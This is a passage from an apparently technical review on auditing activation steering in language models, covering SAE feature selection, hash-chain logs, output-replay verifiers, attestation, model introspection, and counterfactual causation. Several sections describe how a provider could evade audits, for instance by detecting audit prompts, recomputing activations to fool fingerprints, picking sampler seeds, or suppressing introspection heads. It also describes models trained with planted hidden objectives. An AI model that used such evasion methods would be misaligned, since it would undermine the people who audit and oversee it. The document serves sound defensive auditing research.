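The answers alone did worst, although an answer full of emojis seems the obvious place to look for an emoji direction. Ye and colleagues argue that the useful activations occur when the model is about to produce the behavior, not after it has done so. They tested this with 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. If the prompt is "big", the model has to compute "small" before writing it, and that computation is finished afterwards. Directions from the last token before the answer steered far better than directions averaged over a text that included the answer. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of timing, because it also switched from a single token to an average.

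In another test, they took the directions derived from prompts with answers and removed their component along a direction derived from just before the behavior. The success rate fell from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen and from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, which supports their explanation.

Ye and colleagues also improved the directions by subtracting activations from a matched prompt that kept the final question and the start of the answer but omitted the instruction and examples. For averaged directions on Gemma, this raised the success rate to 0.863, from 0.601 with an ordinary contrast. A record of this method should also include the matched prompts. In the refund case, one engineer might collect activations from finished offers and another from the moment just before an offer. Both could record "contrast on refund replies", even though their directions would differ.

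### Input scores, output scores and readable labels

Arad and colleagues give each feature one score for what activates it and another for what amplifying it does. They first apply the logit lens, which puts a feature's decoder direction through the model's last step, as if it were a finished residual stream vector, and gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 tokens with the highest scores form a list ℓ. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens, T, that are in this list:

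S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral text "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the feature. In each run they take the token from ℓ that the model ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(not amplified)

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, even a rank of 256 multiplies p by 0.999, so the output score is usually close to a plain change in probability.

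The feature that is active on "primary" and made the model repeat "school" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature for "hair" at layer 22 of Gemma 2 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately makes the model write coherent sentences about hair. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma models and seldom found one that scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. Labels usually describe inputs, so an engineer who searches the labels in an early layer will often find features that do little to promote the matching words.

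Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark where a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2. On Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, which are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold improvements. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which roughly fits a comparison with the SAE scores that AxBench's developers had published, 0.191 and 0.140. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 for both layers.

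In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether a dictionary with clear labels is also good for steering. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict which other passages would activate it, scoring the fraction of correct predictions. They measured steering by having another model rate the presence of the concept, compliance with the instruction, and fluency.

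They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE of every pair also steers better and 0 if there is no relation. It was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Because the comparison is between whole SAEs, it doesn't show whether features with accurate labels steer better than others in the same SAE, which an engineer with a list of search results would want to know.

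Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Among only those features, the association fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The selected features steered the model better than features chosen by output score, scoring 0.328 against 0.233 on Gemma 2 2B (41% higher) and 0.289 against 0.255 on Gemma 2 9B (13% higher). The 52.52% average improvement over the output score given in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points between two gains over unselected features.

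### Wrong labels and retrained dictionaries

A wrong label gives a false reason for selecting a feature, so the trace fails even if every file survives. McKenzie and colleagues selected 26 features that they called "off-topic detectors". After reviewers commented, they renamed the features "self-correction-associated latents", partly because Goodfire's automatic labels are unreliable for many features. About half of the 26 also had effect sizes near zero or below, meaning they were about as active on on-topic text as on off-topic text, or more active. The old name remains in the figures and the code, where someone tracing an intervention could easily mistake it for a finding. A safer record identifies the feature by its number and direction, and stores the label with its date and author.

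Another problem is that retraining an SAE on the same data can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The overlap varied with the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to break up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

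If the shop lost its SAE and the developer trained a new one on the same data with a different seed, the new SAE might have no counterpart to feature 4,217, and any counterpart would almost certainly have a different number. Identifying the feature therefore requires the original SAE file, or at least the stored direction d, and not just the training data and code.

### The 26 features from Ember

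To select the same 26 features, McKenzie and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer 38 prompts without steering, then shuffled the answers so that none stayed with its own prompt. They submitted the matched and shuffled pairs to contrast(), a function in Goodfire's feature programming interface, Ember, which returned the 26 features. In February 2026, Goodfire announced in a notice on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API, so researchers can't count on being able to repeat that call.

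Much of the rest of the chain survives. The SAE's weights are in a 4.3 GB file on a public model-sharing site, on Goodfire's page *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*. The page's history shows that someone renamed the file, so a reader could have trouble finding it from a record that gave only the file name, but could still identify it from a hash. Neuronpedia's *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf* still lists the SAE's features by index in 2026 and links to the same file. McKenzie and colleagues published their code and a list of the 26 features with activation statistics. An engineer with enough hardware can therefore repeat the intervention by setting those features to zero.

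The engineer can only approximate the original selection, by putting the matched and shuffled pairs through Llama and the SAE, computing every feature's value and ranking the differences. Neuronpedia has announced an API call that returns the most active features for a custom prompt, which might avoid the need to run a 70-billion-parameter model, but Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* listed search by running the model as available only on request. Either way, the new list might not contain the same 26 features, because the original selection depended on how contrast() combined values across tokens and where it cut off the ranking. If the lists differed, the engineer couldn't tell whether the original selection was wrong or the new formula was different. Saving the tool's complete output, version and scoring formula at the time of selection would guard against this.

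### Reference feature atlases

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a numbering of features that stays the same when a new model arrives. An atlas is a sparse dictionary trained on several models at once. One encoder reads the activations of all the models in a reference panel on the same text, and each model has its own decoder:

z = E(h₁, …, h_k)

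ĥᵢ = Dᵢ z

The panels had four models and the atlases had 65,536 features. A language model writes a description of each feature, and Wu and Che treat that description as a hypothesis to test. To add a new model, they freeze the atlas and fit only a new decoder, D*, which predicts the new model's activations from z. A feature then has the same number and description in every model, but a different direction in each.

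Wu and Che trained two atlases from a pool of five models, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, and then attached the missing model to each. They checked the fit by replacing the model's activations with the atlas reconstruction and measuring the shift in its next-token probabilities as a KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The divergence was between 0.17 and 0.44 for panel members, 0.43 for Mistral and 1.25 for Qwen. The reconstruction left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's unexplained, so much of what happens inside an attached model has no atlas number.

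The shared numbers were still useful for steering. Wu and Che found the atlas features that differed most between refusing and complying, then added as many as ten of the matching directions in each attached model. Mistral then refused 58% of 100 harmful prompts, up from 28%, and Qwen refused 98%, up from 74%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless prompts.

To create a test with a known answer, the two attached models were trained to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. A small second dictionary was then trained on whatever the atlas failed to reconstruct. Its top-ranked feature matched the planted objective in all six paired runs. On Mistral, the best match ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained on two models. This is a good result for finding unusual behavior, but it is little evidence of stable identifiers, because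 the second dictionary is new for each model and its feature numbers are no more permanent than those of any other SAE.

An atlas would also change what an intervention record can contain. Its encoder reads the panel's activations, not the attached model's, so steering the attached model leaves z unchanged for the same text. The record could still give the atlas number and the strength, but not an achieved value like the 1.4 in the refund example. An engineer would have to run the four panel models on a text even to measure how active a feature was on it.

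The numbers are only stable within one atlas. Wu and Che never compare them between their two atlases, although the atlases share three of their four panel models. A record that cites an atlas number therefore has to include the atlas's hash, just as one that cites 4,217 has to include the hash of its SAE, but one atlas and its descriptions can be used for several models.

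## How can an outsider know that the record is complete and unaltered?

The shop and its suppliers write and store every record described so far. A customer who disputes the refund reply, or a regulator who looks into it, sees only what they hand over. The record could mislead that outsider in three ways. Someone may have changed it afterwards, for example by lowering the logged strength from 6 to 2 once the complaint arrived. It may have been false from the start, for example if the service applied a strength of 9 and logged 6. Or it may leave something out, such as a feature that the service also amplified at layer 20. Cryptography is good at detecting later changes, but someone has to check the computation itself to show that the record was true and complete.

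### A hash chain with three entries

The usual protection against later changes is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the shop's log has three entries. The hashes here are invented and have four characters, while those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, engineer sets feature 4,217 to strength 6 | GENESIS | a41f |
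| 2 | 09:20, manager approves the setting | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | 10:12, service writes reply 881 with this setting | 7c02 | e95b |

The software computes a41f from the fixed word GENESIS and the content of entry 1. It computes 7c02 from a41f and the content of entry 2, and e95b from 7c02 and the content of entry 3. An auditor checks the log by repeating these calculations in order, starting with entry 1.

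If the engineer later changes the 6 to a 2, the auditor computes 30d8 for entry 1 where the log has a41f. The engineer could write 30d8 into the log, but entry 2 still contains a41f as its previous hash. To hide the change, the engineer also has to recompute entries 2 and 3, and the chain then ends in b16e instead of e95b. The forged chain is consistent, so only someone who kept a copy of e95b can detect the change.

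The outsider is therefore protected only if the shop sends the last hash to someone else before the dispute begins. It could send the hash to an independent timestamping service every evening. A copy of the hash held elsewhere also makes it possible to detect entries removed from the end of the log. If the engineer deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain ending in 7c02, and nothing in the log shows that a third existed.

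Signatures make forgery harder. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. If the manager signs entry 2, the engineer can't rebuild the chain alone, because the new entry 2 would contain a different previous hash and need a new signature from the manager. The engineer and the manager could still rebuild it together. Append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones or their deletion, helps an outsider if someone other than the shop controls it.

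A hash chain secures a record against later changes, but it does not ensure that the record was true or complete when written. If the service applies a strength of 9 and logs 6, the false entry still gets a valid hash. If it intervenes on layer 20 without logging it, the chain has no gap, because the next entry follows the last one logged.

### Audit trails for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies hash chains to records of a model's whole life, from its training data to incidents after release. In one example, a bank's assistant leads a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. The bank then has to find out which version was running, with which settings and with whose approval, but this information is often scattered across email threads and configuration files.

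The design has a capture layer, a store layer and a use layer. In the capture layer, small pieces of software report events such as the start of fine-tuning, an evaluation, a deployment or a change to the serving configuration. People use a command-line tool to log their own decisions, which can be approvals, waivers of standard controls, or attestations, such as a statement about a data set's license. Each entry includes the decision's owner, the reason for it, the models or deployments it covers, and any conditions. The store layer links all events in a hash chain, with optional signatures. In the use layer, an auditor checks the chain, selects the events for one model or deployment, and compares what changed between two versions.

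The design has no event type for a change to the model's internals, such as an intervention on activations. Its serving events cover prompt templates, sampling settings, retrieval, tools and safety filters. But every event has a free-form field for details, so the shop's engineer could log a configuration change and put the hash of the intervention record in that field. For a system such as CRL, whose log has an entry for every token, the field could hold the hash of each reply's log.

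Ojewale and colleagues also built a small Python library with a component that logs a hash of every request and reply. A customer who kept the exact text of a reply can compute its hash and ask for the matching entry. If there is none, the log is incomplete. This test can't show whether an existing entry leaves out an intervention.

Ojewale and colleagues say that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. This is true only if the auditor has a separate copy of the last hash, as the three-entry example shows. Ojewale and colleagues mention external timestamping as an option for the store layer, but their library's check only replays the chain. They are more careful about what a trail explains, writing that it establishes the order of events but does not show that one event caused another.

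*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a library for tracing a conclusion back to the events that led to it. The library has six event types: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. Each event lists the earlier events it depends on, so a reviewer can pick a decision and see everything behind it in order, much like the provenance chain for the refund reply. AuditWeave has no event type for an intervention either, but an engineer could log the intervention record as a source and link each inference to it.

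Nakrani ran 2,000 trials in which a program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry, and the check caught every change. This result follows from how hash chains are built, so it confirms that the code works. Deleting the last entry breaks no link, so the 500 deletion trials presumably removed earlier entries or compared the log with a stored ending. The timing result is more useful. Logging took about 22 microseconds per event, so logging each token of a 200-token reply would take about 4.5 milliseconds, which is too little to justify leaving out a per-token log.

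Nakrani states the limits more openly than Ojewale and colleagues do. AuditWeave assumes honest recording, and it offers no defense against someone who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain. For the refund reply, the shop controls the storage, and the outsider has reason to doubt the shop.

### Why outputs alone can't locate an intervention

An outsider who doesn't trust the log could instead test the service by sending it many messages and studying the replies. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a preprint by a consultant in São Paulo, considers assistants that quietly favor a sponsor's product or a government's framing of an issue. It argues that such tests can't reveal where a bias comes from, because the same bias could come from training, a hidden prompt, retrieved documents, or a change to the activations or logits. Camargo calls this the Inference Attribution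 Problem.

The core of the argument is a short proof. Take one context, and let P(w) be the model's probability for each next token w, with logits z(w). Let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities that somebody wants the service to produce. The support condition is that Q(w) is above zero only where P(w) is above zero. Now change every logit to

z'(w) = z(w) + ln(Q(w) / P(w))

With S as the sum of exp(z) over all tokens, the softmax formula gives exp(z(w)) = S · P(w), and therefore

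exp(z'(w)) = S · P(w) · Q(w) / P(w) = S · Q(w)

The values of Q add up to 1, so the new sum over all tokens is still S, and dividing by S gives exactly Q(w). Where Q(w) is zero, the logit becomes minus infinity. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the support condition can fail only if the sampler has discarded some tokens or a tiny probability has been rounded to zero.

Suppose the shop's model can only continue with "refund" or "replacement":

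| | "refund" | "replacement" |
|---|---|---|
| P, the original model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Logit before | −1.609 | −0.223 |
| Change, ln(Q/P) | +0.916 | −0.470 |
| Logit after | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Q, the service's output | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two changes differ by 1.386, or ln 4, which matches the shift in log-odds in the original refund example. That shift came from an addition at layer 15, while this one comes from an adjustment to the final scores. A third shop might use a differently trained model that gives 0.50 with no intervention. Customers could not tell the three shops apart even if they collected a million replies from each.

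Camargo assumes that the differently trained model exists, but doesn't show that any real network could match Q in every context. Such a model does exist for the simplest kind of steering. If a service adds 6d after layer 15 at every token, including those of the prompt, an engineer can store 6d permanently as a constant that the layer adds to its own output. The edited model does the same arithmetic without a separate steering step that could be switched off, so an outsider can't always tell an intervention on activations from an edit to the weights.

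Despite this result, an outsider can still detect a change if the vendor offers a trusted copy of the same model. A consistent difference between the two is evidence of some alteration. The proof also doesn't show that two arbitrary causes will look alike in practice. To match Q in every context, the service would need to obtain Q each time, perhaps by running the other model as well. A fixed addition at layer 15 leaves its own pattern of changes across thousands of prompts, and an investigator with the model's weights could test whether that pattern fits the outputs. Camargo accepts that open weights or access to probabilities reduce the problem, and offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models.

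Real outputs also carry traces that are left out of the idealized proof. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies the serving software and the hardware from prompts and responses alone, because tiny rounding differences occasionally change a token. But a provider might recognize an outsider's test messages. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which compares a provider's answers with those of a trusted deployment, considers a provider that spots known audit prompts and passes them to the genuine model. A shop could similarly switch off feature 4,217 whenever a message looked like a test.

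### Checking the computation

As a stronger check, a third party can replay the computation, which can expose a service that did something other than what it declared. However, it is difficult to tell a hidden change from ordinary rounding differences.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this with a shared random seed. Many samplers add a random number g to each logit, multiplied by the temperature T, and pick the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same random numbers. The verifier's score for the provider's token is the gap between the best total and that token's total:

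δ = (z(best) + T · g(best)) − (z(claimed) + T · g(claimed))

If the verifier and the service pick the same token, δ is zero. Suppose T = 1 and the seed gives 0.9 for "refund" and 0.1 for "replacement". Without steering, the totals are −0.71 and −0.12, so the verifier expects "replacement". The steered service has totals of 0.21 and −0.59, so it writes "refund". The verifier records δ = 0.59, the difference between its own two totals. A single gap like this could have an innocent cause, so the method averages δ over many tokens.

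In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected a model with weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Smaller changes were harder to detect. With Qwen3-30B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to distinguish from the differences between two types of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues list compressed models, sampling errors and simulated bugs among their tests, but not steering. The method should also detect a strong intervention that changes many tokens, but a weak one could be indistinguishable from rounding noise.

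To check an intervention record, the verifier would run the model with the declared intervention switched on. Large gaps between this run and the original output would mean that the record is false or incomplete. The customer should supply the seed, because a dishonest provider who was free to choose it could search for one that hides an undeclared intervention. If the unsteered model gives "refund" a probability of 0.20, the provider would need to try only about five seeds on average to find one that produces it. Matching the whole reply would take many more attempts.

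Other methods compare activations instead of tokens. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the last layer's activations, made from the 128 largest values at every 32nd token. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it, and compares the values. Computers store each number as an exponent, which sets its size, and a set of digits. The main test allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ.

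Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 differences. Runs with an instruction secretly added to the prompt had at least 67, even when it was a short instruction to praise tacos, and runs with a different model had at least 125. Ong and colleagues warn that minor prompt changes or slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect than the alterations they tried. They didn't test activation steering. An addition at layer 15 carries through to the last layer, but whether it would push the count above the cutoff of 38 probably depends on its strength.

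Steering also reveals a deeper weakness in fingerprints. A dishonest service could write the refund reply with feature 4,217 amplified, then run the finished text through the unmodified model and submit those activations. The verifier would do the same calculation and find a perfect match. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, such a fingerprint shows that the model's activations fit the text, but not that the model generated it. Checking the tokens with a fixed seed would detect this, because the unmodified model would have produced different words.

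Several newer methods look at more of the computation:

- *TensorCommitments* (2026) explicitly considers an adversary who tampers with activations, which puts steering within its scope. That sets out what the method is up against, and a measured detection rate for a steered feature would be separate evidence.
- In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider saves hashed activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and the client has a block of its choice recomputed. If the provider adds 6d inside that block, the recomputed result won't match. With eight blocks and one random check per reply, the client would catch the addition in one reply out of eight, and at least once in 20 steered replies with a probability of 93%.
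- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) begins with an even smaller check, which it calls a strawman. The client picks one random value in the provider's list of activations and recomputes it from the values that feed into it. Steering would usually escape this check. After the addition at layer 15, every later value follows correctly from its inputs, so only the few thousand values at the point of the addition are wrong.

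A full cryptographic proof would leave no such gaps, but generating one takes far too long. Ong and colleagues calculate that one existing system would need about 23 days to do so for a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Hardware attestation

Replay requires the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. Hardware attestation offers a way around this. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields its contents from the computer's owner. Before it runs a program, it computes a hash of the code and signs that hash with a key built into the chip. Camargo suggests a signed statement of the form

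R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

The refund service would hash its intervention record, which contains the rules that alter the model's behavior while it runs. An outsider who has the record can hash it too and compare the results.

Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a hash of the code it ran, can help show that the record was true when written, which a hash chain can't establish. It can also help show that the record is complete, because an undeclared addition at layer 20 would have to be somewhere in the signed code. But the hash only identifies the code, so someone has to read the code and confirm that it applies the rules in I and no others. The outsider also has to trust the maker of the chip.

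Camargo's statement leaves another gap because it covers the configuration at a certain time, not a particular reply. The shop could run the attested service but answer the customer from a second, undeclared one. Adding hashes of the prompt and reply to the signed statement would tie it to that exchange. Even then, as Camargo notes, attestation only confirms which rules ran, and people still have to judge whether those rules are fair or legal.

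### Asking the model

All these checks require either a trusted copy of the model or the provider's cooperation. It would be much simpler to ask the model whether someone has altered its computation.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can detect changes to their own internals, using eight models with up to 15 billion parameters. The software gave a model an ordinary benchmark question, changed part of its internals, and asked whether anything had changed. The changes included zeroing activations, scaling them, adding noise to them and replacing them. Three controls guarded against misleading successes. Sham runs asked the same question without changing anything, so a model could not score well by always answering "yes". Random disturbances with a similar effect on the output tested whether a model detected the specific change or just general damage.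 An unaltered copy of the model read only the visible text, to show how much could be guessed from that text alone.

The models did no better than chance at telling altered runs from sham runs. In the largest test, with 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs on two models, the AUC was about 0.5007. Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs, but also in 90% of sham runs. Changes to SAE features in Gemma 2 gave an AUC of 0.5026, though from only 192 pairs.

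The altered activations did contain the missing information. A simple classifier trained to read them distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen to report one kind of change, it answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs when tested with directions absent from its training. The original Qwen's stated confidence also differed, averaging 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs, but it separated the two with an AUC of 0.647, which is too weak to settle a dispute about one reply.

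The controls were weaker than Ferrara had planned. Only for Qwen did the random disturbances closely match the real ones. For Mistral they had about 40% more effect on the output, and for the other six models Ferrara fixed their size but not their effect. The text-only observer was the weakest of three planned versions. These shortcomings would matter more if the models had succeeded, because stricter controls only make success harder to claim. A bigger limitation for the refund case is that, unlike steering, none of the changes added a chosen concept's direction.

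Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did add such directions in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, and got a very different result. They gave models a prompt with ten labeled tokens and added a concept's direction at one of them, or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position when altered | Correct "none" when unaltered |
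|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

The models scored below chance with random directions of the same length, so the size of the change doesn't explain their success. But Zou and colleagues made the task easier by choosing the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy in earlier trials, and by keeping the 300 concepts that the models had located most reliably. The models could also compare the altered token with nine untouched ones, whereas the refund service alters every token of the reply. These differences, along with the different models and the form of the question, may explain much of the contrast with Ferrara's result.

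Even these success rates would be of little use for monitoring, because Qwen3-4B also wrongly named a position in 10.6% of unaltered runs. If a service steered one reply in 100, false alarms would outnumber correctly located interventions by about 19 to 1.

Zou and colleagues also traced the reports to small groups of attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. When they replaced the outputs of 32 of these heads with values from an unaltered run, the models answered "none" more often, even though the added direction was still there. A provider that can amplify a feature also has the access needed to replace these outputs, so a model's denial is not independent evidence that nobody steered it.

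## When did a recorded intervention cause a particular output?

Even a complete and unaltered record shows only that the service added 6d at layer 15 and that the reply contained "refund". The manager wants to know whether the addition caused the word to appear in that reply. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes type causality, which concerns general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality (also called singular causation), which concerns particular events, such as whether David's smoking caused his cancer last year. "Amplifying feature 4,217 makes refund offers more likely" is a general statement, and it can be true even if this customer would have received the offer anyway.

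### Causal models and the but-for test

A structural causal model gives every variable an equation, except for the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. For the token "refund", a small model looks like this:

h' = h + 6A·d

ℓ = F(h', text)

token = S(ℓ, u)

Here A is 1 if the intervention is on and 0 if it is off, F is the rest of the network, ℓ is the list of logits, S is the sampler and u is the set of random numbers it draws. Setting A to 0, leaving the other equations unchanged and solving them again gives what would have happened without the intervention. An engineer who has the model's weights and the sampler's code knows the equations exactly, whereas people in medicine or law have to guess them.

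The but-for test, which lawyers also use, counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the refund case, the engineer sets A to 0, keeps the text and u unchanged, and checks whether the token is still "refund".

This differs from running the model again because u stays fixed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level, association, covers what tends to occur together. The next, intervention, covers what happens when somebody changes the system and samples again with new randomness. The highest, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened on this occasion with the same randomness. If the engineer runs the unsteered model 1,000 times with new random numbers, about 200 runs produce "refund". This result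 is at the intervention level, so it doesn't show whether this customer's run would have been one of them.

### What two probabilities can establish

The probability of "refund" was 0.50 with the intervention and 0.20 without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much we can infer about a single case from two such probabilities. They use the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur.

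To calculate it, sort every possible random draw into four groups, according to what the model would write with the intervention on and with it off:

| | "refund" when off | another word when off |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" when on | a | b |
| another word when on | c | d |

The first row must add up to 0.50 and the first column to 0.20. The service did write "refund", so the draw was in group a or group b, and the intervention made the difference only in group b. Therefore

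PN = b / (a + b) = (0.50 − a) / 0.50

Nobody can observe a directly, because the service produces each reply either with the intervention or without it. But a can't exceed 0.20, since a + c = 0.20, so b is at least 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 and PN is at least 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. It is also possible that a is 0. Half of all draws give "refund" with the intervention and a fifth give it without, and because these shares add up to only 0.70, the two sets of draws need not overlap. If they don't, b = 0.50 and PN = 1.

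For any pair of probabilities, p₁ with the intervention and p₀ without it, the same reasoning gives

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The lower bound is the exact answer if c = 0, meaning the intervention never prevents a "refund" that would otherwise have appeared. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. The two probabilities can't establish it, even for a feature labeled "offering a refund", where it seems like a safe assumption.

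When p₁ is larger than p₀, the lower bound equals 1 − p₀/p₁, so it exceeds 0.5 whenever the cause more than doubles the probability. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required such a doubling before holding someone responsible, a conservative reading of "more probable than not". The refund intervention multiplied the probability by 2.5, so it meets that standard.

These bounds assume that only the intervention differs between the two conditions. That holds here because the engineer computes both probabilities from the same text. It could fail if someone compared steered replies to some customers with unsteered replies to others, for example if the service amplified the feature only for customers who complained.

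The probabilities must also be for the specific prompt in question. An intervention might raise the average probability of "refund" from 0.20 to 0.50 over 1,000 prompts, yet leave it unchanged on a prompt where it was already 0.98. For that prompt, the lower bound on PN is 0. An average can also hide real effects. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B generate census entries for 114 fictional people, and the median income was the same for men and women. They then changed a person's sex in the text and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The incomes that changed tended to fall for men changed to women and rise for women changed to men.

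Knowing more about how a system works can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows this for cases where someone knows only part of the causal structure. In the refund case, the missing knowledge is how the sampler turns random numbers into words, which the engineer can look up.

### Replaying with the same random draws

If the service stored its random draws, the engineer can tell whether the intervention caused the output. The sampler that Karvonen and colleagues used to verify outputs adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with the probability that softmax gives it. The table shows two possible draws for a model that can only continue with "refund" or "replacement". With the intervention, the logits are −0.69 for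 both words. Without it, they are −1.61 for "refund" and −0.22 for "replacement".

| Noise for "refund" and "replacement" | Totals with the intervention | Totals without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.21 and −0.59: "refund" | −0.71 and −0.12: "replacement" |
| 2.0 and 0.1 | 1.31 and −0.59: "refund" | 0.39 and −0.12: "refund" |

The intervention passes the but-for test with the draw in the upper row but fails it with the draw in the lower row, which would have produced the word even without the intervention. In both cases, the customer sees the same reply and the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.20.

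The unsteered model writes "refund" only if the noise for that word exceeds the noise for "replacement" by more than 1.39. This happens in 40% of the draws that produce "refund" with the intervention on. In the other 60%, the model would not have written "refund" without the intervention, so PN is 0.6 for this sampler.

A different sampler can give a different answer. Many samplers draw one number between 0 and 1 and give each token a share of that interval. If the shares are in a fixed order with "refund" first, "refund" covers 0 to 0.50 with the intervention and 0 to 0.20 without it. The intervention therefore caused the word if the draw was 0.35, but not if it was 0.10, and PN is again 0.6. Suppose the sampler instead sorts tokens from most to least probable. With the intervention, the two words are tied, and if the sampler puts "refund" first in a tie, it still covers 0 to 0.50. Without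 the intervention, "replacement" covers 0 to 0.80 and "refund" covers 0.80 to 1. No draw gives "refund" in both conditions, so PN is 1. The intervention also prevents "refund" for every draw above 0.80, so monotonicity fails.

All of these samplers produce each word equally often, so an observer couldn't tell them apart however many replies he or she collected. Yet between them the samplers reach both ends of the range that Tian and Pearl derived. Ravfogel and colleagues state the general principle that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention but different counterfactuals.

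They prefer the Gumbel sampler, partly because it has a property called counterfactual stability. If the model's probabilities change while the noise stays the same, a different token can replace the original only if the new token's probability rose relative to the original's. The sorted sampler violates this, because its draws above 0.80 switch from "refund" to "replacement" when the intervention comes on, although the intervention made "refund" more likely. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that, with more than two options, if a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each logit, only Gumbel noise reproduces softmax. But a sampler doesn't have to add noise. Chatzi and colleagues cite later work which found that other mechanisms are also stable and that stability doesn't suit every application.

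A real service's code determines the algorithm, so the replay has a definite answer. That answer is still a weak basis for blame if sorting a list differently would reverse it. A manager would learn more from seeing both the yes or no and the range from 0.6 to 1, since the range doesn't depend on the sampler.

Storing the draws takes little space. A Gumbel sampler uses one random number per vocabulary token at every step, but Chatzi and colleagues store only the state of the random number generator, which in PyTorch is a list of 16 integers. They recreate the noise from that state. They save a state for each generated token because a single seed isn't enough when a replay starts partway through. If the engineer restarted the refund reply at its sixth token with the original seed, the sampler would reuse the random numbers from the first word, "We".

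If nobody stored the draws, Ravfogel and colleagues can infer what they might have been, provided that the service used Gumbel noise. For each token in the text, their method

1. draws a value for the winning total, from a Gumbel distribution that depends on all the logits;
2. draws totals for the other tokens, keeping each below the winner's;
3. subtracts the logits, which leaves a set of noise values that would have produced the observed token.

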